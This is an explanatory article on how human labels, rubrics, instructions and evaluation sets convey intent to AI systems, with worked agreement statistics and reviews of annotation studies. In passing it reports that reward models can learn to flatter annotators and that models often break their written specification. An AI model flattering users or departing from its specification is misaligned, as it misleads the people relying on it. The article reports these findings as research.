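# Where people are needed in labelling and evaluation data to keep AI behaviour in line with human intent

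## Labels, inference data and degrees of human participation

A machine-learning system gets most of its behaviour from data and only a little from rules written by programmers. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until its outputs fit examples supplied by developers, who then test the result on further examples. Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on huge amounts of text from books, code and web pages. That text contains a lot of information about language and the world, but almost none about what a particular company or hospital wants its system to do.

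People supply the missing part, most of it also as data. They sort examples into categories, grade answers, pick the better of two replies, write test questions and draft standing instructions for a system. The work is slow and expensive, and language models do a growing share of it.

All this work is meant to convey *intent*, which is what the people responsible for a system, or affected by it, want it to do. Intent includes choices they have not yet written down and may not have noticed they face.

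### The data behind a support chatbot

Suppose an online furniture shop uses a general language model to build a chatbot that answers its customers. The model already writes fluent English, but it doesn't reflect the shop's 30-day refund rule or the owner's view that losing a sale is better than promising a delivery date the warehouse can't meet.

The shop might begin with 2,000 old customer messages and ask someone to mark each one as "refund", "delivery", "damage" or "other". Each mark is a *label*, a judgement attached to a piece of data, and the person who supplies it is an *annotator*. Some messages fit more than one category, such as "the table came a week late and it's scratched". The *labelling instructions*, the written rules and examples for how an annotator or a model should label, ought to settle how to mark them. A model that learns from these labels will treat similar messages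 the way the annotators did, whether or not the shop's owner would have agreed.

Preferences are also labels. An annotator reads two replies to the same message and marks the better one. Developers can use many such choices to train a *reward model*, which scores new answers, and then use those scores to train the chatbot. If the annotators favoured long apologies, the chatbot will give them to customers in conversations that no annotator ever saw.

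An evaluation set tests behaviour without changing it. The shop keeps 300 messages out of training and gives each a *reference label*, the label it treats as correct when it checks other labels. This label usually comes from an expert or from several annotators together. Some results need no human grader. For example, a *program check*, code that decides whether a result is correct, can compare the refund the chatbot calculated with the amount in the order database. Open-ended replies are harder to score, so the shop might write a *rubric* for them, a list of criteria that often carry different weights, such as two points for stating the refund deadline and five for making no delivery promise. A person can apply the rubric, or the shop can use a *judge model*, a language model that labels data or scores another model's answers. The evaluation set still has influence, because the shop will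 release whichever version scores best on it. If none of the 300 messages invites a delivery promise, a version that makes such promises will pass.

Finally, the prompt is the text that the model receives when it is in use. One line in it, such as "never promise a delivery date", can change the chatbot's behaviour without retraining. Prompts and evaluation questions are both *inference data*, meaning data given to a model after training to evaluate or steer it.

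The owner's wish about delivery dates could enter at any of these points, as a labelled example, a preference, a test question, or a line in a rubric or prompt, but only if somebody has thought of it first.

### Sorting the tasks by how much people do

Zha, Bhat and colleagues, in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence*, arranged tasks like these into one scheme. Zha and colleagues posted the survey in 2023, and the journal ACM Computing Surveys published it in May 2025. "Data-centric" refers to the practice of leaving the model more or less as it is and improving the data around it. They divide the field into three goals:

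- *Training data development* covers collecting, labelling, cleaning, reducing and enlarging the data that a model learns from.
- *Inference data development* covers evaluation data that resembles the training data, evaluation data that deliberately differs from it, and prompts.
- *Data maintenance* covers understanding the data, checking its quality, and storing and retrieving it. For the furniture shop, this is the job of noticing in March that the refund rule changed in January and that some of the labels are now wrong.

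Zha and colleagues then gave each published method either a level of automation or one of three degrees of human participation. Under *full participation*, people control the process and the method assists them. Under *partial participation*, the method controls the process, but people must supply information continuously or in bulk. Under *minimum participation*, the method controls the whole process and people give input only when needed.

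| Task | What it involves | Degree in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced labelling | Many non-expert annotators each label a share of the data | Full |
| Active learning | An algorithm picks the most informative unlabelled examples, and people label those | Partial |
| Data programming | People write rules of thumb, and software turns them into labels | Minimum |
| Data slicing | Someone or something divides test data into groups to find where a model does badly | Minimum, partial or automated |
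| Distribution-shift sets | Test data differs from the training data, as real use may | Full, partial or automated |
| Prompt writing by hand | People draft and revise the prompt | Partial |
| Prompt search | A program generates or learns prompts | Automated |

Two of these tasks can involve different degrees of human participation, depending on the method. For data slicing, *Data-centric AI* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), a shorter companion paper, gives the example of a model that is less accurate for women than for men. A person who suspects this can define the two groups and compare them, while an algorithm can search through thousands of possible groups and report those where the model performs worst. Similarly, a team can simulate a shift in the data by reweighting examples it already has, or it can collect new ones.

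The degrees also measure how much labour people contribute, not how much influence they have on the labels. In data programming, a person may write only twenty rules, which counts as minimum participation under the scheme. But those rules shape every label in the dataset, so an error in one rule does far more damage than one crowd worker's error on one message.

### The claim that people are often the only way

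One of the survey's four research questions is when and why human participation is essential. Zha and colleagues answer that most labelling tasks and several tasks in inference data development need it, and that it is "often the only way to ensure" that an AI system's behaviour "aligns with human intentions". They describe choosing how much people participate as a trade-off between efficiency (less human labour) and effectiveness (a closer match with what people want).

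The survey covers 192 papers, found mainly through Google Scholar and selected for relevance, quality of venue and number of citations. It sorts the methods in those papers but includes no experiment that removed people from a task and measured the effect on the resulting system. Its tables therefore record how researchers designed their methods, and its sentence about "the only way" is a judgement based on that record. The judgement may well be right, but sorting the methods cannot establish it.

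"Ensure" is also too strong given the survey's own account of labelling, since full participation can still produce labels that miss the intent. Zha and colleagues note that guidelines for crowd workers can be ambiguous, so that annotators judge the same case differently. They suggest running small pilot studies, or having several workers label each example and combining their answers into a consensus label.

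The claim also conflates making a decision with getting it into the system. Almost by definition, only the furniture shop can decide whether its chatbot may promise delivery dates. Whether a person must then read 2,000 messages to get that decision into the system is an empirical question, and the answer can change as models improve.

### Language models as annotators

People's role in labelling has changed a good deal since 2023. Zha and colleagues noted that strong models made it feasible to label data by model, but their tables have no row for it. Early results were mixed. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers at recognising stance and emotion, and others in which a small change to the prompt shifted the labels. Model labelling has since become routine, and according to *DALL* (2026), which presents a data-labelling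 system, people increasingly validate or correct a model's labels instead of producing them all from scratch. This risks automation bias, in which people rely too heavily on the model's suggestions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists and humanities scholars, still treats models as an addition to human expertise, not a substitute. In formal tests in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), models qualified to replace a human annotator in about half of the setups, depending mainly on the task.

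*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines how well papers in language research report their use of human annotators. In 2023, such a project would have had full human participation, with people reading every paper. Instead, 12 annotators labelled 41 papers by hand, covering 72 separate annotation tasks. At least two people read each paper, and the team had a procedure for settling disagreements. This labour cost an estimated €6,300. The team used the settled answers as reference labels to compare six language models, then had the best one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, extract the same information from 1,603 more papers, which produced records of 2,667 tasks.

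People thus labelled under 3% of the tasks, but they also devised all 26 reporting categories, wrote the instructions and decided what counted as correct. None of the three degrees of participation fits this well, because people participated fully in the scheme and the reference labels but hardly at all in most of the labelling. The weakness is that the team checked the model on a rather different mix of papers from the one it went on to label. Papers on open-ended text generation made up 44% of the large set but only 10% of the hand-labelled one.

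In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also had a language model read papers that they could not label by hand. They checked the model against human labels on 125 papers and reported its labels only for questions on which its accuracy exceeded 75%, so their reliance on the model varied by question within a single project. Today, the degrees in the 2023 scheme are best treated as a starting point, with a fresh check for each task using current models.

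### Measuring agreement

Such a check needs something to compare the model with, and often no independent truth exists. Researchers can test whether code runs, but Omar and colleagues note that human judgement defines the correct label when the question is whether a response is good. Researchers therefore look for *agreement*, which means that several people working independently give the same labels more often than chance would produce.

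Say three annotators at the furniture shop each mark every chatbot reply in two batches of five as acceptable (A) or unacceptable (U). One batch comes from an early version of the chatbot that makes many mistakes, and the other from a later version that makes few.

| Reply | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A | A A A |
| 2 | A A A | A A A |
| 3 | U U U | A A A |
| 4 | U U U | A A A |
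| 5 | A A U | A A U |

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of annotator pairs whose labels match. Three annotators form three pairs on each reply, or 15 pairs per batch. In both batches, 13 of the 15 pairs match, so raw agreement is 87%.

Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure that takes its name from the academic Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for chance. It compares the disagreement that occurred, $D_o$, with the disagreement one would expect if the same labels had landed on the replies at random, $D_e$:

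$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Values below 0 mean that the annotators disagree more than chance would explain.

The early batch contains eight A's and seven U's. Of the 105 ways to draw two labels from these 15, 56 give a mismatched pair, so expected disagreement is 53%. Observed disagreement is 2 pairs in 15, or 13%, so alpha is 1 − 0.13/0.53, or 0.75. The later batch contains fourteen A's and one U. Only 14 of the 105 possible pairs mismatch, so expected disagreement is 13%. Observed disagreement is also 13%, so alpha is 0.

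Raw agreement is misleading in the later batch because one label is so common. Annotators who hardly read the replies would still agree most of the time, and a program that labelled every reply "acceptable" would match 14 of the 15 human labels. One label usually dominates like this when a system works fairly well, and the rare label tends to mark the replies the system's owner most needs to catch.

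An alpha of 0 means that the batch contains no evidence that the annotators can agree on which replies are bad. It doesn't mean that they were careless. Alpha is also very unstable with so few items. If one more annotator had marked the fifth reply as unacceptable, it would have been 0.46, and if all three had, it would have been 1. A real check needs many more replies, including enough bad ones.

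The threshold for a good alpha depends on the task. Social scientists commonly rely on data at 0.8 or above and draw only tentative conclusions from data down to about 0.67. Omar and colleagues, who include subjective tasks such as choosing the better of two responses, regard 0.2 as enough to indicate that annotators share some signal. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, human annotators agreed with one another at 0.585, and the best model agreed with the reference labels at 0.606. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the reference labels had been discussed and corrected and the individual annotators' labels had not. Still, they suggest that the task is hard for trained readers and that the model did about as well as one of them.

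Agreement can still hide a failure to meet the owner's intent, though. If the shop's labelling instructions never mention delivery dates, all three annotators may accept "your sofa will arrive on Friday". A model that copies them will agree with them perfectly, and the owner will discover the error only when the sofa doesn't arrive.

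## Stating what is wanted: written instructions and human examples

The furniture shop's annotators all accepted "your sofa will arrive on Friday" because nobody had told them not to. A written rule that replies must not promise a delivery date would exclude that reply, but it would leave many others unclear. "Your sofa should be with you by Friday" could be a promise or an estimate. "Most sofas arrive within five working days" gives no date for this order, though some customers will infer one. Customers would notice the difference between a chatbot that avoids all three replies and one that avoids only the first, yet both follow the rule on a fair reading.

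The argument that intent must come from people starts from the fact that many behaviours fit the same written rule, so something has to choose among them. A language model can choose, but it draws on its training text and its prompt, and people wrote most of both. If the answer is somewhere in that material, the model can repeat it and extend it to new cases. If the owner has never decided whether "should be with you by Friday" is acceptable, the model will still produce an answer, but it can't be the owner's decision because the owner hasn't made one.

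### What written rules leave open

Writing the rules as general principles doesn't close the gap. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, can't concentrate and asks a chatbot why. The chatbot is supposed to be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid making patients anxious. Annotators can use these principles to justify different choices. One who puts accuracy first might prefer a reply that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while one who cares most about avoiding anxiety might prefer a reply that tells the user to relax and get some sleep.

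Buyl and colleagues sort such choices into three kinds. In a *consensus* case, every relevant principle favours the same reply. In a *conflict* case, at least two principles favour different replies, and in an *indifference* case, no principle decides between the replies. Conflict and indifference cases need further judgement, and Buyl and colleagues found that they made up a large share of the choices in two datasets of human preferences about safety. Annotators also often went against the principles in consensus cases, so some of what looks like judgement is probably error or arbitrariness.

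The further judgement always enters somewhere. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, says it can enter through the annotators' instructions, tie-breaking rules, the method for combining labels or later stages of training. The finished label doesn't show this, so a dataset can look as if it follows a published list of principles when annotators, or the engineer who wrote the tie-breaking rule, made many of the decisions.

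Longer documents help, but they have gaps too. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested five OpenAI models against the company's detailed specification of how they should behave, using three judge models to check compliance. The test concentrated on scenarios where models' answers differed widely. In 49.4% of those scenarios, all five models broke the specification, if an objection from any one judge counts as a breach. These shared failures often resulted from problems in the specification itself.

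### Inferring intent from behaviour

If the owner writes nothing, a system can't work out the shop's intent just by watching what the owner does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't infer preferences from observation alone.

Their setup has three parts. A *policy*, $\pi$, is what a person does in every possible situation. A *reward function*, $R$, gives each action in each situation a score for how much the person wants it. A *planner*, $p$, turns wants into actions, and it contains all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. An explanation of the person's behaviour is then any pair for which

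$$p(R) = \pi$$

The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes this equation true. One such planner ignores $R$ and always outputs $\pi$, which proves the theorem. Any set of wants is therefore compatible with any behaviour, under some assumption about how the person fails to act on those wants. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the policy is fully known.

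Suppose the shop's owner has refused for years to name delivery dates, even when the shop lost sales as a result. Those refusals fit two explanations. The owner may care more about keeping promises than about sales, or may care only about sales and be terrible at getting them. In the second case, a helpful chatbot should start promising dates at once.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't single out the sensible pair $(p, R)$, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Reversing both parts of the sensible pair gives a person who wants the opposite of $R$ and always acts against those wants. The behaviour is the same, and the description is only slightly longer. Some absurd pairs, such as a person who wants nothing and merely happens to act this way, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann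 argue, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complicated than these.

People can work out what others want, so they must be using something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call it *normative assumptions*, meaning shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows how much depends on these assumptions when the person being observed is still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that the learner's choices become nearly optimal over time, the observer can identify the preferred action in each situation, but generally not how the other actions compare. If the observer instead assumes that the learner picks options less often the worse they are, according to a fixed formula, the observer can bound the error in the whole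 reward function.

Labels are also behaviour, so the theorem applies to them. A reward model typically treats an annotator's choice between two replies as a noisy sign of which is better. If annotators favour replies that confirm what they already believe, the model can learn to flatter. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) asks whether anyone could detect such a bias from the choices alone. Instructions are useful partly because they add the assumption, missing from the choices, that the annotator was trying to apply a particular rule.

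The theorem doesn't show that a person has to label anything in particular. A programmer could supply the missing assumptions, and so could a language model trained on millions of pages in which people explain each other's motives. Either way, the assumptions still come from people, but those people may have provided them long ago and for another purpose.

### Models that already predict human judgements

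The main objection is that models have read so much human judgement that they may be able to predict what the owner would say, which would make asking a formality. A good deal of evidence suggests that models can predict people's answers. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) reviews studies in which models matched people's answers in economic games, film choices, moral judgements and political settings.

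The same review lists failures, which are worse for individuals than for groups. In one study, GPT-4 couldn't reproduce a particular person's answers to a psychological questionnaire. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites findings that models' answers vary less than people's and lean towards some cultures' norms. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave models a survey experiment that people had already taken, about how accurate a claim seems, and ran the same statistics on both sets of answers. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but didn't consistently reproduce their size.

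All these results, good and bad, came from comparing a model's answers with human ones. Hoq and Weninger needed people's answers to find that the effects were the wrong size. So even when a model predicts very well, people still have to supply the labels that show how good it is and where it fails. This is much less work than labelling everything, and tasks where models have a long record of matching people should need even less.

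The objection is even weaker when no standard has been set yet. A model might correctly predict nine out of ten of the owner's rulings on borderline delivery replies, but when the two disagree, the owner is right by definition because the ruling creates the standard.

### Three roles for an annotator

Whether a forecast of an annotator's judgement is good enough depends on the reason for wanting that judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles the judgement can play. Existing projects often mix these roles without saying so.

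Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with them. A designer who thinks such an annotator got a case wrong can overrule the decision.

Under *evidence*, annotators know something the designers don't. It may be a fact, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or a community's view, such as whether a word is offensive. A designer who ignores good evidence makes a mistake.

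Under *authority*, annotators decide, and their judgement counts because of who they are. They may, for instance, be a randomly chosen, representative group of the people the system will affect. Coyne likens such a group to a small legislature. The group can settle a question on which reasonable people disagree without claiming to have found the correct answer.

| Role | A question that suits it | What makes the answer count |
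|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which reply best fits company policy? | It matches what the designers would say |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this reply true? | The annotator is in a position to know |
| Evidence about a community | Would most people find this offensive? | The annotators reflect or understand the community |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this reply? | The annotators have standing to decide |

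Different roles need different checks. Agreement between annotators is a sensible measure when they are all aiming at the designers' view or at a fact, but it makes little sense when the purpose is to record how a population differs or to let representatives vote. In those cases, a low alpha may accurately reflect their disagreement. Instructions should also make the role clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that this left them guessing whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views.

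A model can plausibly take over extension, because the only aim there is to reproduce the designers' judgement, and the designers can test whether it does. It can also give evidence if its answers prove reliable. But even a model that perfectly predicted a citizens' panel's vote would have no authority to decide in the panel's place, just as an accurate opinion pollster has no authority to pass laws. It could still apply what the panel decided, as when a representative group writes the list of principles, or constitution, that a model then uses in training.

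A shop owner may tell the chatbot to use its own judgement about delivery dates. That is also the owner's decision, and the owner remains answerable for the promises the chatbot makes. Because the owner is entitled to set the shop's policy, most labelling extends that policy to new cases. Annotators therefore need a good account of the owner's view.

### Drafting, piloting and revising instructions

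Nobody writes a correct account of what is wanted at the first attempt, mainly because people discover what they think by looking at specific cases. The usual method is to draft short instructions, try them on a small set of examples, study the disagreements and revise.

Suppose the draft reads, "Mark a reply as unacceptable if it promises a delivery date." Three people independently label the same 40 replies, chosen to include some awkward ones, and disagree on six. When they review the six together, they find that two are slips, where someone missed a sentence. In another, the customer needs the sofa before moving house, and the rule against dates conflicts with an instruction to answer the question asked. The other three are versions of "should be with you by Friday", which one annotator read as an estimate rather than a promise.

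The annotators deal only with the slips. The rest go to the owner, who decides that "should be with you by Friday" is unacceptable because the customer will stay at home on Friday. The owner accepts "most sofas arrive within five working days". The revised instructions include both replies and the reason: *a reply that names a day for this customer's order counts as a promise, even with "should"; a statement about deliveries in general does not.* A second pilot needs new replies because the annotators now remember the answers to the old ones.

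Borderline examples improve instructions more than obvious ones, which annotators would have got right anyway. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on maths tutoring with 29 labels. Each label's entry had fields for an explanation, clear examples, borderline cases that still qualify, similar cases that don't, and cases well outside the label. Most of these fields were sparse at first, and two education experts filled them in over six months. Each week they labelled new material separately, compared answers, argued until they agreed and then rewrote the entries.

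That is a lot of work, and teams are tempted to cut it. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 students label the attitudes that speakers express in TED talks. The students were trained, practised and discussed hard examples in class, but had no time for the recommended rounds of talking through their disagreements with each other. They did not reach high agreement. The missing rounds may be one reason, but the categories are notoriously hard to separate and the students were labelling in a foreign language, so the study doesn't show how much the rounds would have helped.

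### What a few labels add to the guidelines

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) provides an unusually clean measurement of how much examples add once good written guidelines exist. It uses collections of search queries for which professional assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, had graded passages of text from 0 to 3. A 0 means the passage is irrelevant, and a 1 means it is related to the query but doesn't answer it. A 2 means it has some answer, which may be unclear or buried in other text, and a 3 means it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer.

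A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the guidelines and wrote three short programs for each query, which then graded every passage with no further help from the model. The final grade was the programs' average, rounded down. In one version the model saw no grades for the query in question, only the guidelines, the overall share of each grade and some graded passages from other queries. In the other it also saw up to 16 passages for that query with the assessors' grades. Agreement with the assessors, in Krippendorff's alpha, rose as follows:

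| Collection | No labels for the query | 4 labels | 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.613 | 0.694 | 0.756 |
| 2020 | 0.483 | 0.587 | 0.649 |
| 2021 | 0.653 | 0.708 | 0.750 |

Sixteen labels per query raised alpha by between 0.096 and 0.166. The first four, one for each grade, produced more than half of the gain, and going from 12 labels to 16 added at most 0.024. Agichtein and colleagues think the likely reason is that the labels show where the assessors drew the line between grades, which the guidelines leave open.

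One query, for instance, asks for an "example of what a family advocate does", and one of the passages lists the duties of a child advocate, including assessing the family and giving it practical help. The guidelines award 2 for "some answer", but they don't specify whether a child advocate is close enough to a family advocate to count. The assessor gave the passage 2, but the programs written without labels looked mainly for the words "family advocate" or "parent advocate" and gave it 0.

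The labelled passages for this query included some about victim advocates and nurse advocates, which the assessor had also graded 2. They didn't have to mention child advocates to show that the assessor read the term broadly. The programs written with these passages accepted other advocates who work with families or children, so the child-advocate passage now got 2.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the passage directly and had no labels for the query, also gave it a 2. So a model can sometimes guess a cut-off correctly from general knowledge, but only the assessor's grade showed that this guess was right.

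The choice of passages mattered more than their number, because the model needs examples from both sides of a boundary between grades to place it. When the labels came from the three passages that best matched the query's keywords, alpha hardly changed, probably because those passages didn't cover all the grades. In another test the model had 64 labels per query, of which fewer than five on average were for relevant passages, although about half of the passages to be graded were relevant. The programs then did worse than with no labels.

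The main weakness of the headline result is that Agichtein and colleagues picked the same number of passages from each grade by using grades the assessors had already given. A new project wouldn't have those grades and should expect smaller gains. The gain was also small, from 0.392 to 0.424, on a collection of long documents where few were relevant.

When the model wrote general guidelines from ten labelled queries, agreement on other queries fell slightly. Many of the cut-offs seem to have been specific to a particular query, such as how broadly to read "advocate", rather than part of an unwritten general policy.

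### Sending people the cases on which models disagree

A team without grades needs another way to find the informative cases. He and colleagues used disagreement between models. They took the tutoring project's instructions as they stood in January 2026, before most of the six months of revision, and had six models from different companies label 6,595 remarks by tutors. For each remark they computed

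$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the models that chose label $c$ and $n$ is the number of models. $D$ is 0 when all six agree and 1 when all six differ. An even split between two labels gives 0.39.

The two experts then each labelled 60 disputed remarks and wrote down their reasons, without seeing the models' labels. Another model, GPT 5.6 Sol, used the 120 labels and reasons to rewrite the instructions. He and colleagues also tried giving the experts different work, and tested each set of instructions by having the six models use it to label 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled earlier.

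| Instructions | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
|---|---|---|
| January draft | 53.4% | – |
| Model revises alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edit the model's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed remarks and give reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | See below |

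The model working alone did not improve, even with the disputed remarks and all six models' reasons for their choices. This material showed where the category boundaries were unclear, but not where the experts wanted them. Asking the experts to approve the model's proposals barely helped, perhaps because a plausible sentence about a category is easy to accept, whereas deciding a case requires them to choose where the boundary lies.

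The experts spent three hours labelling the 120 disputed remarks, but they did so after six months, when they had already worked out what the categories meant. Their labels put that understanding into a form that models could use. Experts without that understanding might have had much less to convey, so the result does not show that three hours can replace six months. Each expert estimated that the whole project took about 300 hours, including labelling the test remarks.

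The experts' own version may also have been at a disadvantage. They wrote it for people to read, and when the instructions changed, they didn't revisit labels they had already agreed on, so some of the test labels may reflect older rules. This was one project with two experts, and even with the best instructions, the models were wrong on about a third of the remarks.

Models, like human annotators, can agree with each other because they make the same mistake. Under the January instructions, the models scored only 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even for the ten labels with the least disagreement. A pilot should therefore include some cases on which the models agree.

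## Choosing annotators and recognising when they cannot judge

Clear instructions don't help annotators who lack the knowledge to apply them. With the revised rule on delivery promises, almost anyone can tell whether a reply from the furniture chatbot names a day. But if the chatbot tells a customer that each shelf of a bookcase will safely hold 40 kilos, three careful annotators can agree that the reply is clear and polite without knowing whether the shelf can hold that weight.

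### Matching people to the question

The cheapest annotators come from crowdsourcing platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where many people do short tasks for small payments. They suit questions that need only ordinary reading, such as whether a message is about a refund. The advertised price can mislead, because a project also pays for work it has to discard. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models decide whether "they" refers to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of their 41 crowd workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 and were more accurate than the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English.

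Trained annotators work on one project for weeks or months. They practise on examples, get feedback and can ask what a rule means. They cost more per person, but are worth the extra money when the instructions are long or the distinctions are subtle, as with "should be with you by Friday". They can also report that a rule doesn't work, which someone earning a few cents per task has little reason to do.

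Domain experts are necessary when the right answer depends on knowledge that no reasonable set of instructions could supply. An engineer can check how much weight the shelf will hold, but has no special insight into whether the chatbot should mention the limit to every customer or only to those who ask. Because experts are expensive, projects often save them for reference labels and hard cases, as the maths tutoring project did with its two education specialists.

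Members of the affected public are the best judges of how a reply comes across to them, and they also have the right to decide some questions. If the shop wants to know whether its replies to complaints sound dismissive, it should ask customers, including those who complain.

The question "Is this a good reply?" mixes all these questions together. The shop will get better labels by splitting it up and having a trained annotator look for delivery promises, an engineer check the load limit and customers judge the tone.

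### How many people per item

Most labelling tasks use only three to five people per conversation, according to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%.

The real gains from majority voting can be much smaller, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowd workers checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. Majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time, but would have been right roughly 90% of the time if the workers' mistakes had been independent. Some sentences presumably misled most of the people who checked them, and asking more people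 would not correct those errors.

When there is no right answer, extra people help measure how opinions are divided. Suppose 40% of the shop's customers would find a certain reply rude. A panel of three random customers has a 35% chance of labelling it rude by majority vote, and a panel of five has a 32% chance, so the label depends heavily on who is on the panel. A more accurate label would be "40% find this rude", and the shop needs about 100 people to estimate that figure to within ten percentage points.

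### Checking the work

A project can check its annotators by hiding items with known answers among the ordinary ones. This catches people who aren't reading, provided the test items look like the rest. Giving an annotator the same item twice catches people who answer at random. Comparing annotators with each other picks out anyone who often disagrees with the group, though that person may be the only one who read the instructions properly.

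Preferences are harder to check because two careful people can prefer different replies, so a surprising choice doesn't prove carelessness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, treated this as a principal-agent problem, in which an employer (the principal) can't see how much effort a worker (the agent) makes. In their model an annotator treats a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. If an expert labels the same items, the two will agree with probability

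$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average over all items of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the chance that a careful annotator prefers the first reply and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. When the replies are close in quality, both chances are near one half and $\bar{c}$ is near 0, so agreement stays near 50% however hard the annotator works.

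If the annotator instead sees the same item twice, the two answers match with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who change their minds. It should be small, and it doesn't depend on whether the expert shares the annotator's tastes. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Check | Careful on every item | Careful on 80% of items |
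|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear choices ($p$ and $p_e$ both 0.95) | 90.5% | 82.4% |
| Expert, close choices ($p$ and $p_e$ both 0.6) | 52.0% | 51.6% |
| Repeated items ($\delta$ = 0.1) | 95.0% | 86.0% |

Liu and colleagues estimated how many items an expert would have to check in four real preference datasets. Three of them required checking 100 to 500 items per annotator, even on the generous assumption that the expert knows how likely people are to prefer each reply. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so the expert would be redoing much of the job, and someone would then have to check the expert's work. The fourth dataset contained mostly clear choices and required far fewer checks.

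For close choices, repeating items is a better check than comparing answers with an expert's, but it assumes that careless people answer at random. An annotator who always picks the longer reply will answer the repeats consistently. A project should therefore also include some clear-cut items on which that rule gives the wrong answer, such as a long reply that promises a delivery date next to a short one that doesn't.

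Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found a serious problem with another possible check, asking annotators to explain their choices. Fifty crowd workers chose between pairs of AI replies and then justified each choice on a separate page. On 200 occasions, this page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and 91% of the time they didn't object. One participant had picked a reply that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". These justifications of rejected replies were no different from genuine ones in length or writing time.

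The original choices may still have been sincere, since the swap came afterwards, when participants could no longer compare the two replies. But a fluent reason is poor evidence that someone chose with care. Testing the finished reward model is unlikely to reveal the problem either. When Wu reversed 10% of the training labels at random, the model's accuracy at picking the preferred reply fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

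### Paying for careful work

Companies often pay annotators a basic wage plus a bonus for passing a quality check. Liu and colleagues compared this with linear pay, which rises with each checked item the annotator gets right. They measured how much the company loses by not being able to see the annotator's effort directly. With $n$ checked items, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under linear pay, the best rate any contract can achieve in their model, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under a bonus. To halve the loss, a company needs twice as many checked items with linear pay and more than three times as many with a bonus.

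The bonus does worse because extra care matters only to people near the pass mark. Those well above it can relax, and those far below it may as well give up. But both schemes reward whatever the check measures, so annotators paid for agreeing with each other will learn to guess what the others will say.

### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

Two annotators may disagree because one made a mistake, the rule is unclear, one knows something the other doesn't, or they want different things. In a small project, discussing the disputed items, as in the delivery-date pilot, can reveal the cause. If both still hold their views afterwards, the disagreement is real and a majority vote would hide it.

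Nobody can do this for thousands of items, so researchers look for patterns. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) partly for this purpose. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of age groups and ethnicities, and had each of them rate the same 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. In each conversation, a person had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. It was important to judge raters by how they worked, because removing people for disagreeing with the majority would have deleted the differences that the dataset was meant to record.

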